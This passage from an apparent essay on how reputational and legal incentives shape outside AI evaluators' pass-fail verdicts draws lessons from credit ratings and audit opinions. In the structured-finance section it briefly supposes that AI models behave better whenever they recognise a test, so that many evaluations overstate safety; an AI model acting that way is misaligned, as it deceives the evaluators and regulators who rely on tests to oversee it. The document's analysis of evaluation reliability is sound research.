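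The direction of the bias depends on which mistakes become visible. If a developer ignores a warning and releases the model without incident, readers may decide the evaluator was alarmist. Harm from a model that an evaluator passed may be slow to appear or hard to trace to the model. In that case, a pass is safer for the evaluator's reputation.

Experts may also leave out details that would let readers test their competence. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, compares the advice "do this" with "do this only if a certain condition holds". The condition an expert gives predicts whether the action is right only if the expert is competent. Including it improves the advice on average, but also shows the reader how competent the expert is.

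In one case, unconditional advice is right 50% of the time, and a competent expert's conditional advice is right 90% of the time. The reader thinks there is a 25% chance that the expert is competent, and so expects conditional advice to be right 60% of the time. If the advice proves right, the reader's estimate of competence rises to 37.5%. If the advice proves wrong, the estimate falls to about 6%.

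Now suppose the reader rehires the expert unless this estimate falls below 25%. The expert always keeps the job after giving unconditional advice but loses it 40% of the time after giving conditional advice. They will leave out the condition if they value the job at more than a quarter of what they gain when the reader decides correctly. An AI evaluator in this position would write "does not reach the threshold" and omit "unless users can retrain the model", even though the condition might be the most useful part.

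Davies found that the reader can get the fuller advice by either guaranteeing the expert's job or ruling out rehiring, because the expert then has nothing to lose. The expert also always includes the condition if its payoff rises in proportion to the reader's estimate of its competence. The problem arises when an expert loses more from looking less competent than it gains from looking more competent, as an evaluator with one large client probably does.

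### Avoiding the look of bias

An evaluator may worry more about seeming biased than about seeming incompetent. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studied an adviser who wants exactly what the reader wants, but whom the reader suspects of favouring one side. Even an adviser without vanity may lie to look impartial, just so that readers will believe its honest advice in future.

Suppose readers think there is an 80% chance that an evaluator is unbiased, and that a biased one would pass every model to please developers. An unbiased evaluator's test gives the right answer 90% of the time. If readers assume that unbiased evaluators report honestly, a fail proves that the evaluator is unbiased, even if the model turns out to be safe. A pass lowers readers' confidence that the evaluator is unbiased to 29% if the model turns out to be dangerous. If the model turns out to be safe, their confidence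 still falls slightly, to 78%, because biased evaluators pass safe models more often than unbiased ones.

The honest evaluator therefore has a reason to fail some models that it thinks are safe. An evaluator that readers suspect of alarmism instead has a reason to pass some models that it has concerns about. Morris showed that if the evaluator cares enough about its reputation, its messages convey no information.

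Morris's theory also gives a reason not to remove reputational pressure altogether. The pressure makes biased advisers give some honest advice to stay credible, and their records may help readers identify them. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. Without reputational pressure, unbiased evaluators would say more, but biased ones might mislead readers more.

### A laboratory test

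These theories are hard to test on real experts because researchers rarely know what an expert privately believed. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, solved this problem by giving people the evidence in a laboratory. In their main experiment, 94 participants acted as either reporters or judges for 64 rounds.

In each round, a computer drew a ball from one of two equally likely types of urn. Each ball had a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. In the informative type, the shell always matched the core, while in the other it gave no information about the core. Neither the reporter nor the judge knew which type the ball came from. The reporter saw only the shell and told the judge its colour. The judge then saw the core and estimated the chance that the urn was informative. The reporter's pay rose with that estimate.

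The core had a 60% chance of being blue in some rounds and an 80% chance in others. Reporters could lie only by calling an orange shell blue, and they chose whether to do so before they saw the shell. In the 60% rounds, an orange shell means there is a two-thirds chance that the core is orange, so honesty can be an equilibrium. In the 80% rounds, the core still has a 57% chance of being blue even when the shell is orange, and the theory predicts that reporters will lie.

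Once participants had some experience, reporters chose to lie 51% of the time with the 60% prior and 63% of the time with the 80% prior. The difference was in the predicted direction, but lying at 60% was much more common than in the honest equilibrium. Most reporters behaved similarly under both priors, with about 41% mostly lying and 30% mostly telling the truth. Only 15% mostly told the truth at 60% and lied at 80%.

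The judges also misjudged the reporters' honesty. The researchers estimated that the typical judge thought reporters were more honest at 80% than at 60%, when they were actually less honest. At 80%, judges who saw a blue report and an orange core put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average, when the reporters' actual behaviour justified 44%. The judges were therefore too harsh on mistaken reports, which weakened the incentive to lie but did not remove it.

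Meloso and colleagues then replaced the judges with computers programmed to treat every report as true. With the 60% prior, the share of honest choices rose by 17 percentage points, to about two-thirds. With the 80% prior, it hardly changed. When the computers started out neutral and adjusted to the reports they received, reporters behaved much as they had with human judges. Trust can therefore make experts more honest, but only if honesty is already in their interest, and a few bad experiences can destroy that trust.

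This experiment is good evidence that people hide unexpected findings to look competent. But because the shells had only two colours, the experiment could not show whether people also hide the strength of their evidence, which matters more for pass-fail verdicts. Another limitation is that the judges saw the core in every round, whereas people who read AI evaluators' verdicts may never learn the truth.

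### When readers favour bold claims

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about honesty. In its main model, an expert who knows the truth exactly and a quack who knows nothing compete for a judge's approval. The judge has some rough knowledge of her own and must choose one of them. In the best equilibrium for her, the expert reports the exact truth.

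Suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the judge's estimate is off by at most 0.5. She can rule out any claim more than 0.5 from her estimate. A quack who guesses 0 passes this check half the time, but one who guesses 1 passes only a quarter of the time. If the judge tossed a coin whenever both claims passed, the quack would always make moderate claims. Ottaviani and Sørensen found the same pressure towards safe answers.

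The judge can remove this pressure by favouring the bolder of two plausible claims. In the equilibrium, when a quack's claim passes her check, she chooses it 83% of the time if it is 1 and 42% of the time if it is 0. Both guesses then win about 21% of the time overall, so the quack has no reason to prefer the middle. The expert does best by telling the truth, and the judge picks the expert 79% of the time. Favouring bold claims doesn't make her less likely to pick the expert, because when both claims are plausible, either speaker is equally likely to be the expert.

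For most AI models, the bold claim would be that the model is dangerous. A regulator that could not tell which of two evaluators was better informed would tend to favour the one that gave a plausible warning, so an evaluator with worrying evidence would have less to fear from reporting it.

The result depends on the judge choosing a speaker. If the speakers' rewards matched her belief in their expertise, two plausible speakers would get the same reward, and the quack would go back to moderate claims. The model also has worse equilibria, including one in which she learns nothing. In the AI industry, the developer usually chooses the outside evaluator and has no obvious reason to prefer one that gives bold warnings.

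Hörner and Onuchic extend the result to experts with imperfect knowledge, provided the better-informed speaker knows everything useful that the other one knows. Their proof does not work if the speakers have separate, noisy evidence, as when two evaluators run different tests. A stronger reputation also changes the quack's behaviour. In the example, if the judge thought one speaker was twice as likely as the other to be the expert, but that speaker was really the quack, it would make claims only between −0.5 and 0.5.

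### Whether readers ever learn the truth

The theories disagree about honesty mainly because they assume different things about evaluators and readers.

| Assumption | Makes reports less informative | Makes reports more informative |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' prior opinion | They are nearly certain | They are evenly divided |
| Strength of the evidence | It is always modest | It is sometimes overwhelming |
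| Evaluator's knowledge of its own ability | It knows no more than readers do | It knows how good it is |
| Source of the evaluator's reward | Readers' opinion of its ability | A choice between rivals that favours bold, plausible claims |
| Rival evaluators' evidence | Each has separate, noisy evidence | One knows everything the other knows |

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, an evaluator that knows its own ability can always send some informative message, but its messages remain coarse. It may also exaggerate to appear more able, because better experts tend to hold more extreme views.

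The most important assumption is that readers will eventually learn the truth. In the theory that Meloso and colleagues tested, the reporter has two opposing incentives. Reporting the expected colour makes the reporter look competent before the core is visible, while reporting the core's actual colour makes them look competent afterwards. If nobody ever sees the core, only the first incentive remains, and the reporter always gives the expected answer. An evaluator in that position would keep passing models that readers already thought were safe, whatever it found.

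Concern for reputation should do more to keep cyber evaluations honest than biological ones, because errors in cyber evaluations are more likely to be exposed. If a model can break into computer systems, attackers or defenders may show it within months of release. An evaluator's claim that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon may never be tested by events, and the absence of an attack is only weak evidence against it.

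Readers can sometimes use a later test or a rescoring in place of the truth, as when METR corrected its estimate for GPT-5.4. This lets them judge an evaluator without waiting for a disaster. But it exposes evaluators that publish numbers more than those that publish only verdicts, because an error that makes an exact figure embarrassingly wrong can leave a pass unchanged.

Probabilities are even harder to check, because AI evaluators have few or no known outcomes to compare them with. Credit-rating agencies, by contrast, know whether thousands of past borrowers repaid their debts or defaulted.

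## Credit ratings as a precedent

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to miss payments on its debts. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue most of the ratings that investors use. Like many AI evaluators, these agencies work for the companies they judge and publish a short verdict based partly on information that outsiders don't see. Two episodes in their history come close to experiments on coarse messages. In 1982 Moody's made its scale finer overnight, and in 2010 the American government raised the penalties for careless or biased ratings.

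### From default risk to a letter

A credit rating agency's analysts study a company's profits, debts and prospects to judge how likely it is to default, or fail to pay what it owes on time. The agency then publishes one of 21 grades instead of a probability. S&P's grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA+, AA and AA− down to C, with a separate D for borrowers that have already defaulted. Two companies with the same grade can have different risks of default, and the grade doesn't show how confident the analysts were.

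Rating agencies explain their grades in written reports, which seem to contain information beyond the grades themselves. *The Information Value of Credit Rating Reports* found that investors' returns were worse when an S&P downgrade came with a more negative report.

John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, in a book for investors that sorted most listed railway bonds into letter grades. The grades had no role in regulation, and public information could explain most of them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they still moved prices. If Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, its yield (the annual return that investors demand for holding it) rose. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed for the bonds he rated, a sign that traders worried less that the other side knew more than they did.

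Since the 1970s, the company that issues a bond has usually paid for its rating. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, attribute this arrangement partly to the photocopier, which let investors copy reports they hadn't bought. Because the companies they rate pay them, the agencies have the same conflict of interest as an AI evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract.

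### The investment-grade line

S&P's grades from AAA to BBB− are "investment grade", and those from BB+ down are "speculative grade", or junk. Many investment funds promise to hold only investment-grade bonds, and regulators have often required banks and insurers to hold more capital against speculative-grade ones. If a bond slips one grade, from BBB− to BB+, some of its owners may have to sell even if they think its risk has hardly changed. This sudden change in consequences is called a cliff effect.

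Bad news is usually what pushes a bond across the investment-grade line, so the effect of the line is hard to separate from the effect of the news. *Bond Ratings Matter* (Chen, Lookman and colleagues, 2012) examines a case without such news. In 2005 the bank Lehman Brothers began counting Fitch's ratings when it classified bonds for its market indexes. Some bonds that Fitch had rated more favourably than its rivals had became investment grade under the new formula, although no agency had changed its rating. These bonds had abnormal returns and order flows, whether or not they joined Lehman's investment-grade index.

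A scale with 21 grades can still have a cliff if readers build their rules around one line. The cliff can shrink even if the scale stays the same. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2015) found in *The Rules of the Rating Game* that before the 2008 financial crisis, a downgrade moved prices more if it crossed the investment-grade line. This extra effect almost disappeared after 2010, when Congress ordered federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules.

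If a high rating brings regulatory benefits, a company will pay for it even if investors learn nothing from it. Jankowitsch and colleagues describe a theory in which, once those benefits are large enough, a rating agency earns the most by giving out high ratings without investigating. A law that exempted every AI model that passed evaluation from further safeguards could give AI evaluators the same incentive.

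### What happened when Moody's added finer grades

*The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes* (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999) reports that Moody's refined its scale on 26 April 1982, for the first time in 73 years. Moody's split each main letter grade into three numbered grades, so a bond rated A became A1, A2 or A3.

Agencies usually change a rating after something has happened to the company, so researchers can't easily tell whether investors are reacting to the rating or to the event. The 1982 change avoided this problem because Moody's refined the ratings of all bonds at the same time and without warning, while the companies' risks had not changed (Kliger and Sarig, 2000, *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*). The cliff effect could not explain the results either, because every bond kept its old letter and so stayed on the same side of the investment-grade line.

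Kliger and Sarig compared each new rating with the one investors could have expected. Comparing A1 bonds with A3 bonds would not have been enough, because investors already had views about which A-rated companies were safer. If a bond's price already implied that it belonged in the weakest third of A-rated bonds, investors learned nothing new from an A3, but an A2 was good news.

When a rating was better than expected, the company's bonds rose in value and its shares fell, and the reverse happened when it was worse. The company's total value did not change in either case.

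Good news about a company's safety can hurt its shareholders while helping its bondholders. Suppose a company is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50, and owes its bondholders 80. The bondholders will get 80 or 50, so their bonds are worth 65 on average. The shareholders will get 70 or nothing, so their shares are worth 35. If investors then learn that the company is less risky, and is equally likely to be worth 120 or 80, the bonds are worth 80 and the shares 20. The total is 100 in both cases. When bonds and shares move in opposite directions like this, it is good evidence that investors were responding to information about risk, because a general change of mood about the company would probably have moved both in the same direction.

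Liu and colleagues also found a statistically significant change in yields on the bonds that got worse grades in the refinement. Tang (2009), in *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access*, found that yields before the change partly predicted which companies would get the better numbers. Those companies' borrowing costs still fell further afterwards, compared with companies that got the worse numbers. They also issued more debt, invested more, accumulated less cash and grew faster, so the finer grades affected companies' decisions as well as prices.

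This is the most direct evidence that a coarse scale can keep experts from reporting information they already have. Moody's analysts could tell strong A-rated companies from weak ones, and investors believed them once the scale had finer grades. In the theory of cheap talk, the sender's bias limits how many distinct messages readers will believe, and adding grades beyond that limit conveys nothing more. Moody's old scale can't have reached that limit, but the episode doesn't show where the limit is or whether splitting each grade again would have helped.

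### Why agencies stop at about twenty grades

Agencies could publish a percentage instead of a letter. *Information reliability and welfare* (Goel and Thakor, 2015) uses a version of Crawford and Sobel's theory, in which the agency cares about both issuers and investors, to explain why they don't. The agency wants to inflate ratings a little, but it prefers an honest rating to one that is inflated too much.

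Suppose such an agency wants to understate a company's default risk by half a percentage point, but would rather tell the truth than understate it by more than one point. If it has only two grades, which investors take to mean default risks of 3% and 1%, giving the better grade to a company with a 3% risk would understate that risk by two points, so the agency gives the company the worse grade.

The coarse scale limits rating inflation, but it makes lending less efficient. If companies with default risks of 1% and 3% share a grade, lenders will charge both for a risk of about 2%. The safer company may then drop a good project because borrowing is too expensive, and the riskier one may start a bad project because its loan is too cheap. Goel and Thakor find that coarse ratings reduce welfare, and that competition between agencies can make them coarser. Dimitrov and colleagues add that, in this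 theory, higher litigation costs are unlikely to remove the bias from the coarse scale.

Secret payments may be one reason ratings are coarse. *Seller-paid Ratings* (Kovbasyuk, 2022) models a rater who is paid by the seller and can misreport without direct penalty. Ratings can be precise if the payments are public, but if they are private, the seller tends to pay more for high ratings, and the rater can then credibly give only coarse ones. Outside evaluators of AI models mostly work under confidential contracts, so by this theory readers might get more detailed verdicts if developers published what they pay and on what terms.

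Coarse ratings may also have benefits. In *Can information imprecision be valuable?* (2024), Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor assume that some companies will succeed only if their managers make an effort that lenders can't see. Suppose a company borrows all of the 100 it needs for a project, which returns 140 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Good companies always succeed. Middling ones succeed 80% of the time if their managers make an effort that costs them 5, and 50% of the time otherwise.

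If the agency identifies the middling companies, lenders must ask them to repay 125 to break even, assuming the managers make the effort. The managers would then keep only 15 after a success, so raising the chance of success by 30 percentage points would be worth 4.5 to them. That is less than the effort costs, so they wouldn't make it, and lenders, expecting this, would refuse the loan. But if good and middling companies are equally common and share a grade, lenders can ask both to repay about 111. The middling managers then keep 29 after a success, which makes the effort worth 8.7 to them. That is more than it costs, so a worthwhile project goes ahead.

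This benefit probably doesn't apply to AI evaluation, because it depends on the shared grade making loans cheaper for middling companies. A developer has less reason to make its model safer if it gets the same pass whether the model is just below the threshold or far below it.

*A Bayesian inference model for the credit rating scale* offers a simpler explanation: agencies can't measure risk precisely. An agency may therefore publish broad classes, rather than the detailed ranking behind them, to avoid rating a weak borrower too highly. If so, the problem is thin evidence, which neither disclosing payments nor adding grades would fix.

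### A fine scale can still be wrong

The rating agencies' worst failure came in structured finance, a market where they used all their grades. In this market, a bank packages many loans together and sells claims on them in slices. The lowest slices take the first losses, so the top slice loses money only if a large share of the loans fail. The agencies gave high grades to many slices backed by American mortgages, and those slices then defaulted in 2007 and 2008.

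Suppose a package contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the top slice has about a one in 50 million chance of losing money. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices will fall, and each mortgage has a 32% chance of default if they do and a 2% chance if they don't. Each mortgage's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the top slice now has about a 10% chance of losing money.

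An agency that wrongly assumed defaults were independent would give this slice its highest grade, even on a scale with 100 grades. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake if models behave better whenever they recognise a test. Many separate tests would then overstate safety for the same reason, and reporting the results in finer detail would not correct the error.

### What happened when penalties rose

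Congress responded to the financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010. Before then, agencies usually defended their ratings in court as opinions, which the American constitution protects as free speech. Investors who sued had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. Under the act, they need to show only that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can also suspend an agency from rating a class of securities if its ratings are inaccurate.

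One part of the act made the agencies liable as experts for errors in any rating that appeared in the official documents for a new security. The agencies soon refused to let their ratings appear there, and the market for securities backed by loans froze. The SEC then suspended the rule for those securities.

The penalties fall mainly on optimistic ratings. Investors may sue if a company rated investment-grade defaults, but nobody is likely to sue if a company rated junk survives. Dimitrov and colleagues tested two possible responses. Agencies might have investigated more carefully and become more accurate, or they might have lowered their ratings to avoid looking biased, like the adviser in Morris's theory. In the second case, investors would have learned less from each downgrade.

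The study covered 26,625 rating announcements from January 2006 to May 2012 for bonds of American companies outside finance. After the act, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high as before for companies with similar finances. The odds of a false warning, defined as a junk rating on a bond that doesn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. For an average bond, the probability of a false warning rose by about 14 percentage points. Before the act, a downgrade lowered the price of a company's bonds by 1.02% on average and its shares by 2.46%. Afterwards the declines were 0.65% and 1.25%, although the change for shares was significant only at the 10% level. Price reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

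The first two results depend on the adjustment for companies' finances. Without it, the average rating rose by about 0.7 of a grade and the share of announcements that were false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%, because the economy was recovering. The claim is that agencies were stricter than they would have been with the same companies before.

"False warning" is also a harsh term, because even if a grade correctly implies a 2% chance of default within a year, 98 of every 100 bonds with that grade will count as false warnings. Because defaults are rare, the measure mostly counts low ratings and adds less to the first result than it seems to. Dimitrov and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is stringent and report similar results when they allow two years for a default. The price reactions are better evidence about whether investors learned less, because they don't depend on defaults.

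A further test compared industries by Fitch's market share. Earlier research had found that Moody's and S&P protect their reputations more in industries where Fitch's share is small, because they expect higher future profits there. Where Fitch was weakest, the odds of a junk rating were 2.27 times as high after Dodd-Frank, and the odds of a false warning were 8.21 times as high. Ratings in the other industries did not change significantly. If the act had simply corrected inflated ratings, the biggest changes should have come in industries where Fitch was strong and ratings had been most generous.

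Jankowitsch and colleagues dispute part of this account. Their working paper, last revised in 2018, covers 6,594 rating changes from 2003 to 2014 and includes financial companies. Its "before" period excludes the crisis, which Dimitrov and colleagues include in theirs.

| Study and type of bond | "Before" period | Average price change at a downgrade, before | After Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitrov and colleagues, non-financial | January 2006 to July 2010 | −1.02% | −0.65% |
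| Dimitrov and colleagues, industries where Fitch was weakest | January 2006 to July 2010 | −1.49% | −0.40% |
| Jankowitsch and colleagues, non-financial | January 2003 to November 2007 | −0.70% | −1.10% |
| Jankowitsch and colleagues, financial | January 2003 to November 2007 | −0.45% | −0.24% |

The choice of period matters because price reactions were strongest during the crisis. If a researcher counts the crisis as "before", a return to normal can look like a loss of information. To address this, Dimitrov and colleagues allowed for the level of the stock market and still found that reactions to downgrades weakened where Fitch was weakest. They also found no similar change from the 2001 recession. But the "after" figures for non-financial bonds also differ, at 0.65% and 1.10%, so the choice of "before" period can't be the whole explanation. Jankowitsch and colleagues followed prices for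 two more years and excluded bonds that rarely trade, which may account for some of the gap.

A 2017 study by deHaan compared credit ratings of non-financial companies with actual defaults and found that the ratings became more accurate after the 2008 financial crisis. Even so, sophisticated investors relied less on ratings in their loan contracts.

Another part of Dodd-Frank could instead explain why investors reacted less to downgrades. American companies must generally publish important information instead of giving it to selected investors, and the act ended the agencies' exemption from this rule in October 2010. After that, downgrades more often followed a company's earnings announcement, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) concludes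 that downgrades became less timely because agencies received less private bad news. Investors who had already seen poor earnings would react less to a downgrade, even if the agency didn't fear being sued. But this doesn't obviously explain why the effect was strongest where Fitch was weakest. The agencies also expected the change to have little effect on their access to private information.

The evidence that agencies became warier of rating companies too highly is stronger than the evidence that investors learned less from their ratings. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that markets anticipated more of the upgrades after the Dodd-Frank Act, which suggests that agencies were slow to give good news. Caution can also hurt the companies being rated. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies cut their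 borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies. If a law punished AI evaluators only for passing dangerous models, the agencies' record suggests that evaluators would fail more models, but it doesn't settle whether readers would learn less from each fail.

### Checks that AI evaluators lack

Rating agencies face conflicts of interest, but other people can check their work. Suppose companies with a certain grade should have a 1% chance of default each year, but the true rate is 2%. Among 2,000 such companies, about 40 will default in a year instead of 20, and investors will notice. Suppose an evaluator says that each of 20 AI models has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the true figure is 2%. The chance of seeing no disasters is 82% if the evaluator is right and 67% if the true figure is 2%, so a clean record would do little to show whether the evaluator is right.

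Even for bonds, defaults are a slow way to check the safest ratings. In Dimitrov and colleagues' sample, no company defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating. But bonds also have market prices, which reflect the daily judgments of investors with money at stake. Kliger and Sarig needed these prices to work out which ratings were better than expected. No market puts a price on the chance that a particular AI model will help someone build a weapon, so researchers couldn't repeat Kliger and Sarig's test if AI evaluators adopted a finer scale. They could ask forecasters for probabilities before and after each report, but the forecasters would have few outcomes to learn from.

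Credit rating agencies and investors are trying to predict the same event, whether a company will pay what it owes, and one agency's BBB is roughly comparable with another's. Two AI evaluators, by contrast, can mean different things when they say a model gives "significant" help. Their verdicts can also prevent the event they are about, as when a developer cancels a release after a warning. A company usually still owes the same money after a downgrade, so investors eventually find out whether it pays.

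## Audit opinions as a precedent

A company's accounts are its managers' description of its finances. The company pays an outside auditor to check them, much as an outside evaluator reviews a developer's argument that a model is safe. Audit opinions distinguish less between companies than credit ratings do, because most listed companies get the same favourable opinion every year. Since 2013, regulators in Britain and then in many other countries have made auditors write longer reports while keeping the pass-fail verdict. The regulators did little to change how auditors are paid or when investors can sue auditors, so the reform is a useful test of whether a longer report is enough on its own.

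### Four opinions, of which investors usually see one

An auditor can reach four conclusions about a set of accounts. An error is "material" if it is important enough to influence an investor.

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Does it meet the SEC's requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | The accounts are fair in all material respects | Yes |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a particular matter | No, apart from rare waivers |
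| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair | No |
| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | No |

*AS 3105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, sets out when to use the less favourable opinions. An auditor might give a qualified opinion, for example, because it could not get enough evidence about one part of the business. A reader would then know which part of the accounts to distrust and could still use the rest.

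Investors in listed American companies rarely get that information. Under the SEC staff's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a filing with a qualified opinion is substantially deficient and counts as late, which can stop the company from using simplified forms to sell new securities. The staff presume that accounts which break the accounting rules are misleading, even if a footnote explains how. They may accept a qualification in rare cases, but the company must get a waiver before filing. An auditor that wasn't present when the company counted its inventory must satisfy itself about the inventory in some other way, and its report must then contain no hint of a reservation.

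A reader who already expects a clean audit opinion learns very little from getting one. But the opinion can still be valuable, because the auditor's power to refuse it can make a company correct its accounts. Suppose a company overstates its profit by 10%, the auditor refuses to sign, and the company corrects the figure to get a clean opinion. Readers can't tell this company from one whose accounts were right from the start, but they do have the right profit figure. An AI evaluator could be useful in the same way if a developer had to fix a model's safeguards before the model could pass. Readers still wouldn't learn how much the developer had to fix, or how willingly it did so.

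Auditors of larger listed companies also give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. The regulation requires this opinion to be "either unqualified or adverse", except in the rare case where the auditor could not do the necessary work (text from CustomsMobile, which last checked it in August 2026).

The PCAOB acknowledged in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2017) that the auditor's report "conveys little of the information obtained and evaluated by the auditor". The report had hardly changed since the 1940s, although companies had become more complex and their accounts relied more on estimates. After more than six years of consultation, the board added new material to the report but kept the pass-fail opinion.

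### The going-concern warning

A company's accounts normally assume that it will stay in business. If an American auditor concludes there is "substantial doubt" about this, generally over the next year, it must add a warning to its report, known as a going-concern opinion. The SEC accepts accounts with this warning because they can be fair even if the company is in danger of failing.

The chance that a company will fail is a matter of degree, but an auditor can only include a warning or leave it out. The SEC's manual requires the words "substantial doubt" and rejects conditional language, so an auditor can't write that there would be substantial doubt if the bank refused to renew a loan. The auditor has to decide whether the doubt is substantial, and if it falls just short, the audit report contains no warning.

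Auditors' going-concern warnings appear to be poor predictors of failure. *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty*, a 2013 research review by Carson and colleagues, describes American studies in which roughly 80 to 90% of the companies that received a warning did not fail in the following year. Of the companies that went bankrupt, 40 to 50% had received no warning.

A perfect forecaster could have a similar record. Suppose an auditor knows that 100 companies each have a 15% chance of failing and another 1,500 each have a 1% chance, and it warns about only the first group. On average, 15 companies in each group will fail, so half of the failures come without a warning and 85% of the warnings are not followed by a failure. The auditor has made no mistakes, but it had to express two probabilities as a yes and a no, which readers then judged as predictions.

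A better test is whether adding the warning improves a forecast based on other information. *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?* (Gutiérrez Caro, Krupa and colleagues, 2020) tested this with American data from 1996 to 2015. On its own, the warning predicted defaults about as well as a statistical model based on financial ratios, such as debt relative to assets. When the warning was added to a model that used both ratios and market data, the model predicted 4.4% more defaults, without more false alarms.

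This gain is small, but it comes from a message with only two values, and it is good evidence that auditors know something about a company's prospects that isn't in the published figures. It can't show how much more readers would learn from the auditor's own estimate of the risk, because auditors don't publish one.

Investors' reactions are harder to interpret. *The art of conversation*, a review of research on audit reports (Minutti-Meza, 2021), describes a 2018 study by Myers and colleagues, who found that share prices fall around the time of a warning largely because companies tend to announce their earnings at the same time. After they accounted for this, the warning itself seemed to add little. But *Information Transfer of Bankruptcy Announcements* found that when a company goes bankrupt, its rivals' share prices fall further if its auditor had given no warning. Investors may have taken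 some comfort from the auditor's silence, though a bankruptcy without a warning may also be more surprising for other reasons.

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 without a going-concern warning from its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which collapsed the next year. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005) compared the audit reports of companies that went bankrupt before and after Enron's bankruptcy and found that auditors were more likely to have warned about the later failures.

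That change does not prove that auditors' judgment improved. In the earlier example, suppose that 200 of the 1,500 companies without a warning have a 4% chance of failing, and the rest about 0.5%. If the auditor also warns about those 200, 23 of the 30 expected failures will come with a warning, up from 15. But only about 8% of warnings will be followed by a failure, down from 15%. The auditor has learned nothing more about the companies and has only lowered its threshold for issuing a warning, as rating agencies seem to have done after the Dodd-Frank Act.

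In 2025 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards apply in many countries outside the United States, revised its standard on going concern to require a little more detail. For financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026, auditors will have to state a conclusion on going concern in every report, not only when they have serious doubts. In close cases at listed companies, they must also explain how they assessed the managers' view. This should help readers tell a narrow pass from an easy one, unless auditors settle on standard wording.

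### Lawsuits and self-fulfilling warnings

An auditor's risk of being sued also influences whether it gives a warning. If a company fails after a clean report, investors who lost money may sue the auditor, which usually has more money left than the company. A warning gives the auditor a defence, since investors can't easily claim they weren't warned.

Researchers found it hard to show that this defence works, because auditors mostly warn about the weakest companies, which are also the most likely to fail and attract lawsuits. A simple comparison can therefore suggest that warnings don't prevent lawsuits, or even that they cause them. Kaplan and Williams (2013), in *Do Going Concern Audit Reports Protect Auditors from Litigation?*, dealt with this by estimating two equations together, one for whether the auditor warns and one for whether investors sue. They found that auditors are more likely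 to warn when they face a higher risk of being sued, and that the warning makes a lawsuit less likely.

Two companies with the same chance of failing may therefore get different reports because one has shareholders who are more likely to sue. The report then partly reflects the auditor's risk of being sued, as well as the company's finances. Auditors also have a reason not to warn, because the company may respond by hiring another auditor. The balance between these pressures varies by client, and readers can't see it in the report.

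A warning might also cause the failure it predicts. If a bank reads it and refuses to renew a loan, a company that would have survived may go bankrupt. The effect is difficult to measure, again because auditors give warnings to the weakest companies, and the results differ between countries. Citron and Taffler (2001) found little sign of it in Britain, whereas Vanstraelen (2003) found that a warning did make bankruptcy more likely in Belgium. Auditors who fear causing a failure have a reason not to issue a warning, although if they do and the company fails, the warning looks correct. An AI evaluator's warning can prevent the harm that would have shown it was correct.

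### Longer reports

In June 2013 the British audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), became the first to require an expanded audit report. Auditors had to describe the risks of material error that had most affected their work, explain the audit's scope, and disclose the size of error they treated as material. Minutti-Meza counted the concerns in the 31 responses to the FRC's final consultation and found that 52% of respondents predicted standardised wording and 32% worried that auditors would face more lawsuits or damage to their reputation.

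The IAASB adopted similar rules, which 67 jurisdictions were using by January 2020. Its term for the items that auditors describe is "key audit matters". The American equivalents are "critical audit matters", which the PCAOB (2017) introduced for the largest companies from June 2019 and for most others from December 2020. To qualify, a matter must involve a material part of the accounts and "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". Auditors explain why they chose each matter and how they dealt with it, but do not have to publish what they found.

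How much auditors write depends heavily on the rules they work under. British reports typically contain three or four key audit matters, and American ones one or two critical audit matters. Unilever files accounts under both systems. For 2019, its American report listed two matters, both about taxes. Its report under the international rules listed the same two and three more, on revenue, investments in subsidiaries and intangible assets. Both reports covered the same company and year, so the extra matters cannot reflect a difference in what the auditor knew.

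*Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) tested whether investors learned anything from the new reports. The FRC's rule at first covered only companies with a premium listing on the London Stock Exchange, so the study compared them with companies on AIM, the exchange's market for smaller firms, which kept the old report. It covered the two years before the change and the two years after. If the new reports were informative, trading around the release of premium companies' annual reports should have increased compared with trading on AIM.

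Neither trading volume nor the size of price movements changed significantly after auditors disclosed risks in their reports. Price movements in either direction counted, since a newly disclosed risk might be better or worse than investors had feared. Reports that were longer or listed more risks had no greater effect. Audit fees and audit quality did not change significantly either.

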